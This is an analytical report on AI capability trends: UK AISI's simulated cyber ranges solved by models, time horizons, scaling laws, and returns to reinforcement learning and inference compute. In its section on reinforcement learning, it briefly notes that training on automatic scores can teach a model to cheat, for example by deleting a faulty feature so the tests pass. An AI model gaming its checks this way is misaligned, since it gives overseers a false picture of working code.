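A model solved AISI's Zero Energy range much sooner than AISI expected. AISI spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The range simulates the network of a fictional research company, with separate corporate, management and research sections. The model starts with a connection to the network but no login details, and must recover the scrambled password of the administrator who controls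 the research section's Windows machines.

AISI built a route to the goal into an earlier range, The Last Ones, but not into Zero Energy, so the models had to find their own. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the models forming hypotheses about the protected services, testing them with experiments, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

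Zero Energy was also easier than AISI intended. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal services without first taking over the company's outward-facing machines. The results are therefore better evidence that the models can take over a network from inside than that they can break in from outside.

The next table gives the number of complete solutions on each of AISI's three ranges. The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a weakly defended company network. Cooling Tower is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The run counts for Zero Energy come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

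| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | – | – | 12 of 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | none |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra.

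The underlying improvement may have been smaller than the jump from no solutions to a solution every time suggests. A long attack can fail at any step, so a moderate gain in reliability at each step greatly raises the chance of completing the attack. A model that cannot recover from mistakes and gets each step of a 32-step attack right 90% of the time will succeed in about 3% of its attempts. At 99% per step, it will succeed in about 72%.

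To measure the trend over time, AISI uses a larger set of self-contained security tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a website. It estimates the 80% horizon and limits every model to 2.5 million tokens per task so that results for old and new models are comparable. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes under these conditions. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026, it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth a year, for models since late 2024.

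Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. Leaving out any single earlier model keeps the 4.7-month estimate between 4.1 and 5 months.

AISI's tasks were also nearly too easy to measure these two models. The set contains only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and the sixth as well once AISI removed the token limit. Results under the limit understate what recent models can do, because those models gain the most from using more tokens. Without the limit, however, they succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon.

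AISI's estimate of 4.7 months is close to the roughly four months in METR's data, even though the two organisations use different tasks. The trend is therefore unlikely to come from a peculiarity of one task set. But both sets favour clearly defined problems that a computer can mark, so the agreement provides little evidence about other kinds of work.

### A straight line on a general index

The Epoch Capabilities Index tracks general progress by combining models' results on many tests into a single score. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen at a steady rate of 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. These models work through a problem in writing before they answer. Models without this ability have improved by only 6 points a year.

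A straight line seems to conflict with time horizons that grow seven- or eightfold a year. The two are compatible because a fixed gain in points can multiply the length of task a model can handle. METR's curve for the probability of success, rearranged, shows why:

> odds of success = (h ÷ t)^β

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Here h is the model's horizon, t is the human time, and β is the steepness. With a β of 0.86, doubling the horizon multiplies the odds on every task by about 1.8.

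Epoch AI's index is based on a similar curve. On any test, each extra point multiplies a model's odds of success by roughly the same amount. If the score rises by 14 points a year, the odds grow by a constant factor each year, and so does the horizon. If the horizon doubles three times a year, each doubling corresponds to about 4.7 points.

Long tasks also consist of many steps. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills needed for each one. If a model's reliability on each step rises from 90% to 99%, the number of steps it has an even chance of completing in a row rises from about seven to about 69.

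Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that neither the index nor the horizons can be called the true rate of progress, because no scale of AI ability has equal steps like a thermometer's. A gain of one point, or one doubling, may not mean the same improvement at the top of the scale as at the bottom. The index and the horizons can still reveal a change of pace, and both show that progress sped up during 2024.

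Developers' own versions of the index suggest that progress has sped up again. OpenAI's version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's finding that scores for Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup.

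The Anthropic result includes unreleased models. The blogger thezvi acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a steady rate of progress with a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview. Outsiders also cannot check much of METR's reasoning. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

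### What the tests leave out

Unlike real companies, Zero Energy had no security team to notice an intruder and respond, though its machines had automatic protection. AISI had also turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored login details, because it didn't work well inside the simulation. The models ran without the safeguards that block cyberattacks in their public versions.

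In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. He said the test provides no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, and that it was possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. Attackers might also do better than AISI's agents if they had larger budgets or a person guiding the model.

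Goals are often less clear at work than in a test. METR's November update included some tasks that call for judgement, and the models did much worse on them. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff did not consider any of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard the institute expects of an employee, not even the two at the top of its general index.

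METR's self-contained tasks also differ from work in large private codebases, where a company's programmers know why the code looks as it does, which parts are fragile and what colleagues have already tried. The tasks require little of this knowledge.

OpenAI's published figures come from its own research work, which does involve this kind of background knowledge. Between March and October, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's curve through the middle of each range gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and two and a quarter hours in October. At that rate the horizon doubles every five months, nearly as fast as on METR's tests, but from a much lower level.

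The same calculation puts the 80% horizon at about 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October. These figures are very rough because each curve is based on only two points and 16 minutes is far below the task lengths in the data. OpenAI's staff may also have started giving the agents different kinds of tasks as the models improved. But the slow growth is consistent with *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, in which Naam concludes that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. OpenAI's agents seem to have become much more likely to finish long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones.

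## How does more training compute make a model better at software tasks?

A developer can spend extra training compute on pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, or on reinforcement learning (RL). Researchers can predict the effects of more pretraining fairly well. They know much less about the returns to RL, although RL probably accounts for much of the recent progress in coding.

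### What pretraining compute buys

At each point in the training text, the model gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave that token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They fitted this formula to the losses:

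> L = E + A ÷ N^a + B ÷ D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model), and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with unlimited text, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The term with N is the extra loss from limited model size, and the term with D is the extra loss from limited training text. A and B set the size of these terms, while a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. Researchers call this the Chinchilla formula, after a model that the same team trained based on their findings.

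The original constants were slightly wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart and found that the original team's fitting software had stopped too early. The corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658.

Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so this run used about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. According to the formula, a developer with more compute should increase parameters and tokens at about the same rate, so with ten times the compute, both would increase by a factor of about 3.2.

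| | Chinchilla | 10 times the compute | 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 221 billion | 700 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.4 trillion | 4.4 trillion | 14 trillion |
| Penalty for model size | 0.082 | 0.055 | 0.037 |
| Penalty for amount of text | 0.075 | 0.049 | 0.032 |
| Loss, including E | 1.974 | 1.921 | 1.886 |

The first tenfold increase in training compute lowers the loss by 0.053. This is less than 3% of the total loss but about a third of the avoidable loss, which is the part above the unavoidable minimum, E. The next tenfold increase removes about a third of the remaining avoidable loss, or 0.035. At the growth rates Epoch AI reports, training compute grows tenfold in about 17 months, while the cost of a training run rises about sixfold.

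Later work supports the general pattern more than the exact formula. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms the advice on balancing parameters and text. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula that nearly halves the errors within the range of the models used to fit it, but on the same full set of runs, it barely improves predictions far outside that range. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, warns that choices about training and curve fitting can significantly change the conclusions.

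### Scaling laws for code

For *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025), Luo, Zheng and colleagues trained 117 models of 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters on public code. The loss fell smoothly with more parameters and data, as it does for ordinary text. Their constants in the Chinchilla formula imply that a tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the avoidable loss.

Code needs more training data per parameter than ordinary text does. Luo and colleagues trained three models with 5.4 × 10²¹ FLOP each. The model trained on 150 tokens per parameter had a lower loss than those trained on 20, the usual recommendation for text, or 424. They think this is because code is repetitive, so a model has to train on a lot of it to see anything new. Adding ordinary text to the training data helped when compute was scarce, but made the models worse at code when compute was plentiful.

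Under the Chinchilla formula, the loss on code can't fall below about 0.22. A more flexible formula has no such floor, and it predicted the loss of the three larger runs to within about 1%, compared with errors of 1.7–3.5% for the Chinchilla formula. The flexible formula is therefore the better guide slightly beyond the tested range, but three runs are too few to show what happens with a thousand times more compute.

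The benefit of extra training compute also depends on the programming language. *Scaling Laws for Code* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 1,000 experiments with models of up to 14 billion parameters. Extra parameters and data helped most with Python and least with Rust, a language with strict rules that a small model can learn relatively quickly. For all seven languages tested, more data helped more than a larger model. Adding code in another language, instead of repeating the same data, improved results for six of the seven but usually made Python results slightly worse.

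### From a lower loss to longer tasks

A 0.053 drop in loss makes the correct next token about 5% more likely on average. These gains multiply across tokens, so a correct 100-token passage becomes about 200 times as likely. Solving a programming task rarely requires one exact passage, so the share of solved tasks won't rise 200-fold. But small improvements also compound over the many steps of a long task, as they do in AISI's cyber ranges.

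A model that gets 1% of its steps wrong and can't recover from mistakes has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps in a row. Cutting its error rate by a third raises that to about 104 steps.

If a model's errors fell as fast as its avoidable loss, ten times the pretraining compute would make its time horizon about 1.5 times as long. Pretraining compute takes 17 months to grow tenfold. In that time, a horizon that doubles every four months, the recent pace in METR's data, grows about 20-fold. This calculation is crude, because errors on important steps may fall faster than the loss, and a good agent can notice and undo some of its mistakes. But the gap is large enough to suggest that most of the recent growth in time horizons came from something other than extra pretraining compute.

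### One step of reinforcement learning

Suppose the training software gives a model a program with a bug, along with a set of tests that the repaired program should pass. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe a common version of the training method, which works like this for the bug:

1. The model makes 16 separate attempts at the repair. They differ because the model picks each token partly at random.
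2. The software runs the tests and gives each attempt a score of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.
3. It subtracts the average score from each attempt's score. If 4 of the 16 attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so the successful attempts get +0.75 and the others get −0.25.
4. It adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. A limit on each adjustment keeps one batch from changing the model too much.

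Khatri and colleagues used 48 problems and 768 attempts per step, and their longest run took more than 7,000 steps. Most of the problems were in mathematics, where the software compares the final answer with a known one.

If all 16 attempts pass or all 16 fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. Khatri and colleagues got better results when they ignored such problems and permanently removed any that the model solved at least 90% of the time. As a model improves, its developer therefore needs a steady supply of harder tasks.

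Security work suits this method because a crash is easy to detect. The software can prompt the model for an input that makes a program read or write memory it shouldn't, then run the program on that input with a tool that stops it when this happens. To score a repair, the software checks that the same input no longer causes the crash and that the program still passes its existing tests.

Decisions about how to organise a large program are much harder to score, because their consequences may take years to appear. An experienced programmer can give an opinion sooner, but reviewing each attempt costs money, and another programmer may disagree. Training on automatic scores can also teach a model to cheat. If deleting the faulty feature passes the tests, RL will make the model more likely to delete features.

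### What a model learns from RL

Training a model on one subject doesn't reliably improve it at others. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two open models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tests one model improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its coding but not its results on every test.

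Cheng and colleagues also compared how Qwen solved problems before and after its mathematics training. Its attempts at a problem used an average of 3.24 different approaches before training and 2.66 after. But 12.7% of its answers after training used an approach that hadn't appeared in any of its 16 attempts before training. On one programming problem, all 16 of the original attempts compared every pair of matches directly. After RL, 11 of 16 used binary search, which is usually much faster.

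Reinforcement learning makes a model rely more on approaches that worked in training, including some it rarely used before. This usually raises the share of problems it solves on the first attempt, but in mathematics it often lowered the share solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. On a planning puzzle that the original model rarely solved, both rates rose, from 3.8% to 9.9% on the first attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024 attempts. Someone looking for security flaws who can check every attempt automatically may care more about the success rate over many attempts.

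How much a model gains also depends on its pretraining. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this with chess, where the whole training process could be repeated many times. The researchers pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games and then used RL on chess puzzles. A model earned a reward only if every move in its solution was correct. Long programming tasks are similar, because one bad step can ruin the result.

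The loss in pretraining predicted how many puzzles the models solved after RL. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster during RL. When total compute was small, it was best to use nearly all of it for pretraining, but the best share for RL grew as compute increased. For a model with 20 million parameters, that share rose from 5% to 32%. A one-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics also achieved better results and improved faster after longer pretraining. The best split for a leading coding model could be very different, but the results suggest that pretraining and RL work best together.

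### Is RL running out of cheap gains?

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, argues that reinforcement learning (RL) uses compute very inefficiently because it gives a model so little information to learn from. In pretraining, each token of text provides up to 16 bits of information, or about 3 bits late in training, when the model can already guess much of it. In RL, a pass or fail provides at most one bit, and the model may have to write 10,000 tokens to get it, or a million on long software tasks. RL on such tasks therefore provides roughly a millionth as much information per unit of compute as pretraining.

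A pass-or-fail result provides a full bit of information only when the model succeeds half the time. It provides about 0.8 bits on average at a 25% success rate and about 0.08 bits at 1%.

Ord acknowledges that these are upper limits and may not reflect how much a model actually learns. Partial credit could provide more information. One bit about whether a program works may also be more useful than many bits about the exact wording of a forum comment. He suspects the main drawback of RL's inefficiency will be narrower skills, since developers have to choose which tasks to train on. Cheng and colleagues' uneven results fit this idea.

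In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord also uses OpenAI's published charts to estimate how much additional RL compute improves scores. On competition mathematics problems, 100 times more RL compute raised the score of OpenAI's o1 from about 33% to 66%, while 100 times more inference compute raised it from about 20% to 80%. Each tenfold increase in RL compute therefore raised the score about half as much as a tenfold increase in inference compute, so he concludes that going from 20% to 80% through RL alone would take a 10,000-fold increase. The training curve for o3, the next model, seemed to confirm this, with a 10,000-fold increase raising the score from about 26% to 88%.

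Ord compares RL with pretraining using an estimate that 1,000 times more inference compute improves a model about as much as 100 times more training compute. Training compute typically grew a hundredfold between early generations of OpenAI's GPT models. He estimates that matching the gain from one such increase would take a million times more RL compute.

RL has still improved models with little additional compute because developers started with so little of it. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises the total from 1.01 to 1.10 times the pretraining compute, or by about 9%. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 had reached this point in July 2025. Ord thought that the other leading companies were close and had about one more tenfold increase left that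 would add little to their total compute.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that these numbers rest on very little data. OpenAI's charts have few points, and their compute axis has no numbers. Developers have probably also improved their RL methods since o1 and o3, partly by creating better and more varied tasks. Epoch AI cites the study by Khatri and colleagues, in which the best method gained more than twice as much from each increase in compute as a widely used older one.

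Ord's estimate is very sensitive to this. If the score rose twice as fast with each tenfold increase in compute, the 10,000-fold requirement would fall to 100-fold, and the million-fold requirement to 1,000-fold. His general point that RL has become more expensive to scale is much more secure, because it depends only on how much compute RL already uses.

Models kept improving quickly after Ord published his argument in October 2025. This is consistent with his argument, because he expected one more cheap increase in RL training and further gains from inference. Epoch AI agrees with him that RL helps largely by teaching models to make good use of longer attempts, which make each task more expensive to run.

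### What the RL scaling curves show

Khatri and colleagues provide better data than OpenAI's unlabelled charts. They found that the success rate follows an S-shaped curve as RL compute increases:

> R = R₀ + (M − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^s)

R is the success rate after an amount C of RL compute, R₀ is the starting rate, and M is the highest rate that this model can reach with this method and set of tasks. C_mid is the amount of compute at which the model has made half the gain from R₀ to M. The exponent s sets how steep the curve is.

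In one comparison, the best method had an s of about 2. At that steepness, the model has made 10% of its possible gain when compute reaches a third of C_mid and 90% when it reaches three times C_mid, so this ninefold increase in compute produces 80% of the gain. Beyond ten times C_mid, less than 1% of the possible gain remains.

Raising a model's maximum performance requires changing the model or the training setup, not just training for more steps. In the study, a larger model surpassed an 8-billion-parameter model while using a sixth of the RL compute. Using larger batches and letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of about 14,000 both slowed early progress but raised the final result.

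Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, and it accurately predicted the results at 100,000. (A GPU-hour is one chip working for an hour.) The curve also worked for a run that mixed mathematics with programming. But the test problems came from the same collections as the training problems, and performance on those is easier to predict than performance on new kinds of tasks.

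Cheng and colleagues fitted curves to the first 200 training steps and extrapolated them to step 350, which is nearly double the compute. The predictions held up well in mathematics but were less reliable for coding and planning.

The S-shaped curve and a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis both fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly, but they gave different predictions for later steps. The training run with only mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the run that included programming began to level off. Early results therefore can't show whether a developer is about to reach a ceiling.

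According to Cheng and colleagues, Meta reports that its Muse Spark model's training scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of reinforcement learning steps. Fortune (2026) quotes the company's claim of "smooth, predictable gains". These are Meta's own results on training scores, so they don't show how well the model does on unfamiliar software.

Published experiments are small compared with the largest commercial ones. DeepSeek used about 100,000 GPU-hours of RL for its R1-Zero model in early 2025, only 3.75% of the model's pretraining compute. Khatri and colleagues' longest run used the same number of GPU-hours, though on newer chips. None of these studies tested how RL compute affects the discovery of security flaws, so anyone predicting that effect has to extrapolate from mathematics and ordinary programming.

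### How much comes from better methods?

Models also improve because developers find ways to get more from the same compute. Published estimates of this gain in algorithmic efficiency include about 3-fold, about 6-fold, and 16- to 60-fold a year. Multiplying the gain by the growth in actual training compute gives the growth in effective compute, which is the amount a developer would have needed to get the same results with the old methods.

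The next table combines each estimate with Epoch AI's figure of fivefold yearly growth in training compute. The last column gives the share of doublings in effective compute that comes from better methods.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Yearly growth in effective compute | Share from better methods |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 15-fold | 41% |
| 6-fold | 30-fold | 53% |
| 16-fold | 80-fold | 63% |
| 60-fold | 300-fold | 72% |

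Better methods could therefore account for less than half of the growth or nearly three-quarters of it. Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers define equal performance. Measuring the compute needed to reach a given pretraining loss captures better model designs and training data but misses most of what RL adds. Estimates based on the compute needed to match an older model's scores on coding and reasoning tests include RL, so they show a larger gain.

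Estimates can be even larger when they are based on newer models that match older ones with less training compute. Developers often train a small model on the answers of a stronger one, which is called distillation. An estimate based only on the small model's training leaves out the compute used to train the stronger model. Epoch AI points out that distilled models also do better on standard tests than in general use.

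The company with the best model has no stronger model to copy, so the lower estimates are a better guide to how quickly new hacking skills will appear. The high estimates are more relevant to how soon others can cheaply reproduce an existing skill.

Fortune reports Meta's claim that the new methods behind Muse Spark can match the abilities of the company's previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the compute. Meta made these changes over nine months, so the gain is equivalent to more than 20-fold a year. But Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes the model as the first product of a complete overhaul of its AI work. Some of the improvement may have come from adopting methods that competitors already used, which Meta can't repeat every year.

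Some methods also help more at larger scales, so a single number can't describe their benefit. Khatri and colleagues found that some of the methods that looked best with little compute fell behind with more. In one experiment, doing the model's final calculation with more precise numbers raised the estimated ceiling on performance from 52% to 61%. By that estimate, the old method would not have reached 60% with any amount of compute, so the gain can't be expressed as a two- or threefold reduction in compute. Yet the same change made little difference when they combined it with their other improvements on the same model, so gains from separate methods don't simply multiply.

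Finding better methods also takes a lot of compute. The study by Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, of which its longest run took 100,000. Many of the trials used a lot of compute because short tests could have led the researchers to pick the wrong method. OpenAI's final training runs likewise used a small part of its research and development compute in 2024.

Better methods and more compute are hard to treat as rival explanations, because finding better methods can take more compute. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the recent speed-up at Anthropic, which makes better methods a likely cause. But Anthropic may have needed more compute for experiments to find them. If we count only the compute in the final training run, we would attribute the whole gain to better methods, even if Anthropic couldn't have tested them without thousands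 of extra chips.

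## How much more can a model do when more is spent on each task?

Until late 2025, a larger token budget rarely made an agent much better at security tasks. Models lost track of what they had done or could not recover from mistakes, so extra tokens mostly raised the cost. That seems to have changed with models released since November 2025. They can make good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as testers usually allow, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study with Irregular, a company that tests AI models' security skills.

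### Security tasks

AISI let each attempt use up to 50 million tokens. Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns, each consisting of one command and its result. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when the record of earlier work grew too long, AISI's agent software condensed it, a process called compaction.

Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Models solved about another 8% of the tasks when AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average run cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60. Irregular's runs cost from under $1 for easy tasks to about $20 for most hard ones, and close to $100 for a few.

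These prices are low for so many tokens because the count includes everything the model reads, and providers generally charge much less for text it has just read. An agent usually rereads the record of its work before each new command. With a 100,000-token record, 100 commands use ten million tokens, even if the model writes very little.

AISI illustrates the effect with a model whose success rate rises from 5% with 2 million tokens to 30% with 50 million. That increase in tokens is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points. At that rate, the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens, and the 5.4 after that another 100 million.

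The samples show that success rises with the budget, but they were too small to give exact success rates. AISI also couldn't fully separate the model's contribution from that of the agent software. But older models gained less with the same kind of software, so at least part of the improvement came from the models.

### Two results for software that seem to conflict

Two results from the same AISI research seem to conflict, but both can be right. In a follow-up post, AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on two sets of software tasks, TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found that going beyond the usual budgets added only 1.3 percentage points on TerminalBench and 0.3 on SWE-Bench Pro.

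McFadyen and colleagues tested three generations of models from two developers: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. Each model made ten attempts at every task. In five attempts, the software reported whether each answer was correct, and the attempt ended after the first correct answer. In the other five, the software confirmed only that it had saved the answer. A model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, but the software ended the attempt if another model judged three answers in a row to be the same.

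The next table shows the average gain from raising the budget above its usual level. Where the usual budget is a range, the gain is measured from the top of that range. The last column gives each gain in points per tenfold increase in tokens, which makes the rows easier to compare.

| Test | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
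| TerminalBench 2.0 | 86 command-line jobs | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 changes to real software | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
| FrontierMath | 12 expert-level mathematics problems | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | about 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 questions of expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | about 6 |
| HealthBench | 100 difficult medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | about 0.1 |

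TerminalBench's gain looks small mainly because the token budget rose only 37%, from 7.3 million to 10 million. On SWE-Bench Pro, the budget nearly doubled and success hardly changed, so performance there had levelled off.

AISI doesn't say whether its 25% is a relative increase or percentage points, but it is probably relative. AISI reports a gain of about 22% on Humanity's Last Exam between 1 million and 5 million tokens, while McFadyen and colleagues found a gain of only 11.9 points over the much wider range from 64,000 to 5 million. Final scores on the two software tests were about 66%, so a 25% relative increase means a rise of about 13 points, from about 53%. TerminalBench was therefore still improving almost as fast at the end of its range as before, while SWE-Bench Pro had slowed from about 13 points per tenfold increase to about one.

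The "usual" TerminalBench budget of 7.3 million tokens is also high. Public tests limit the time per task, not the tokens, and 7.3 million tokens corresponds to the longest time limit, 3.3 hours. The median limit is 15 minutes, so many published results probably come from budgets closer to one million tokens, where a model could still do much better with more tokens.

How attempts ended helps explain the difference between the two tests. When models received feedback on whether their answers were correct, they ran out of tokens in 13.2% of attempts on TerminalBench but only 0.3% on SWE-Bench Pro. Nearly all the failures on SWE-Bench Pro came from a model repeating the same wrong answer. A larger token budget would not have helped in these cases unless something else had led the model to try a new approach.

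Letting models answer more than once raised scores on every test. It added 14.4 points to the first-answer score on SWE-Bench Pro and 10.4 on TerminalBench. On SWE-Bench Pro, repeated answers added 16 points with knowledge of whether an answer was correct and 12.7 without it. This knowledge made the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated answers added 25.2 points with it and 9.3 without it.

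These results count an attempt as successful if any of its answers was right. A user who can't tell which answer to keep would do worse. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the last answer, the success rate fell on most of the tests. It didn't fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models tended to keep a correct answer once they found it.

McFadyen and colleagues examined ten models on AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks and found that all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens. They counted a model as improving if it gained at least one point per tenfold increase in tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at the token limit. The other two had stopped improving, the oldest (Claude Sonnet 4.5) at a low score and the newest (Claude Mythos Preview) at a high one.

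### What newer models do with the tokens

A new model can improve on an old one by solving tasks the old one never could, by using fewer tokens, or by succeeding more often on tasks that both can solve. McFadyen and colleagues call these reach, efficiency and reliability. They counted a task as within a model's reach if at least two separate attempts solved it, and measured efficiency and reliability only on such tasks.

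Newer models had greater reach on all six sets of tasks analyzed (the five in the table and AISI's capture-the-flag tasks). Reach increased most on FrontierMath and the capture-the-flag tasks and least on SWE-Bench Pro. Reliability improved on every set except HealthBench. Efficiency improved on four sets, including both software tests and the capture-the-flag tasks, but did not clearly improve on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

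So newer models mainly use a large budget to solve tasks that older models couldn't solve at any budget tested, and they do so more reliably. AISI also found setbacks that the averages don't show: newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the task set.

A developer can partly make up for a smaller training run by using more compute for inference. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that cutting training compute by a factor of 10 requires about 25 times as much inference compute. Ord's comparison of training and inference compute implies a factor of about 32. This substitution works only up to a point, because each model's performance eventually stops rising, and models with more training scored higher at every inference budget in MIRI's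 data. Larger models also gained more from each token on long, hard tasks, so models trained with less compute are least able to catch up on those tasks, where extra inference would be most valuable.

### How the budget changes the measured trend

At AISI's usual limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models have an 80% time horizon of about 2 hours on security work. With 50 million tokens, the horizon is about 14 hours. If the horizon grows as a power of the budget, these two points give the exponent:

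> 20^x = 7, so x = ln 7 ÷ ln 20 ≈ 0.65

Doubling the budget then makes the horizon about 1.6 times as long, and doubling the horizon takes about 2.9 times as many tokens. Another recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours with the same increase in budget, which gives a similar exponent of 0.6.

AISI also looked at the fewest tokens any agent needed for each of 289 software and security tasks. This minimum grew in proportion to the time a human needs for the task, raised to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1. By that rule, 20 times as many tokens should be enough for tasks 20 to 70 times as long. But the horizon grew only sevenfold, which suggests that agents also fail at long tasks for reasons other than running out of tokens.

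This comparison is shaky, however. The fit includes only tasks that some agent solved, so it leaves out those that need the most tokens. AISI's round figures for a minute, an hour and a week of human work also don't match its fit. They imply that token use grows much faster than human time, so a 20-fold budget would cover tasks only five or six times as long. The Last Ones, a 20-hour task, fits the lower range better. No model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens, or 1.5 million per hour of human work, and at that rate a 40-hour week would take about 60 million.

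A higher token limit also makes progress look faster, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. For models released over the past year, AISI's fitted trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives the doubling times as 40–50 days at the higher limit and 67–91 days at the lower one. Both are much shorter than AISI's earlier estimate of 4.7 months, which covered models since late 2024.

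A 40-day doubling time is too uncertain to project far into the future. The 14-hour horizon is already longer than the longest task in AISI's set, so the newest points depend on a handful of tasks and on the shape of the fitted curve. The direction of the effect is more certain because it appears in individual models as well as in the trend.

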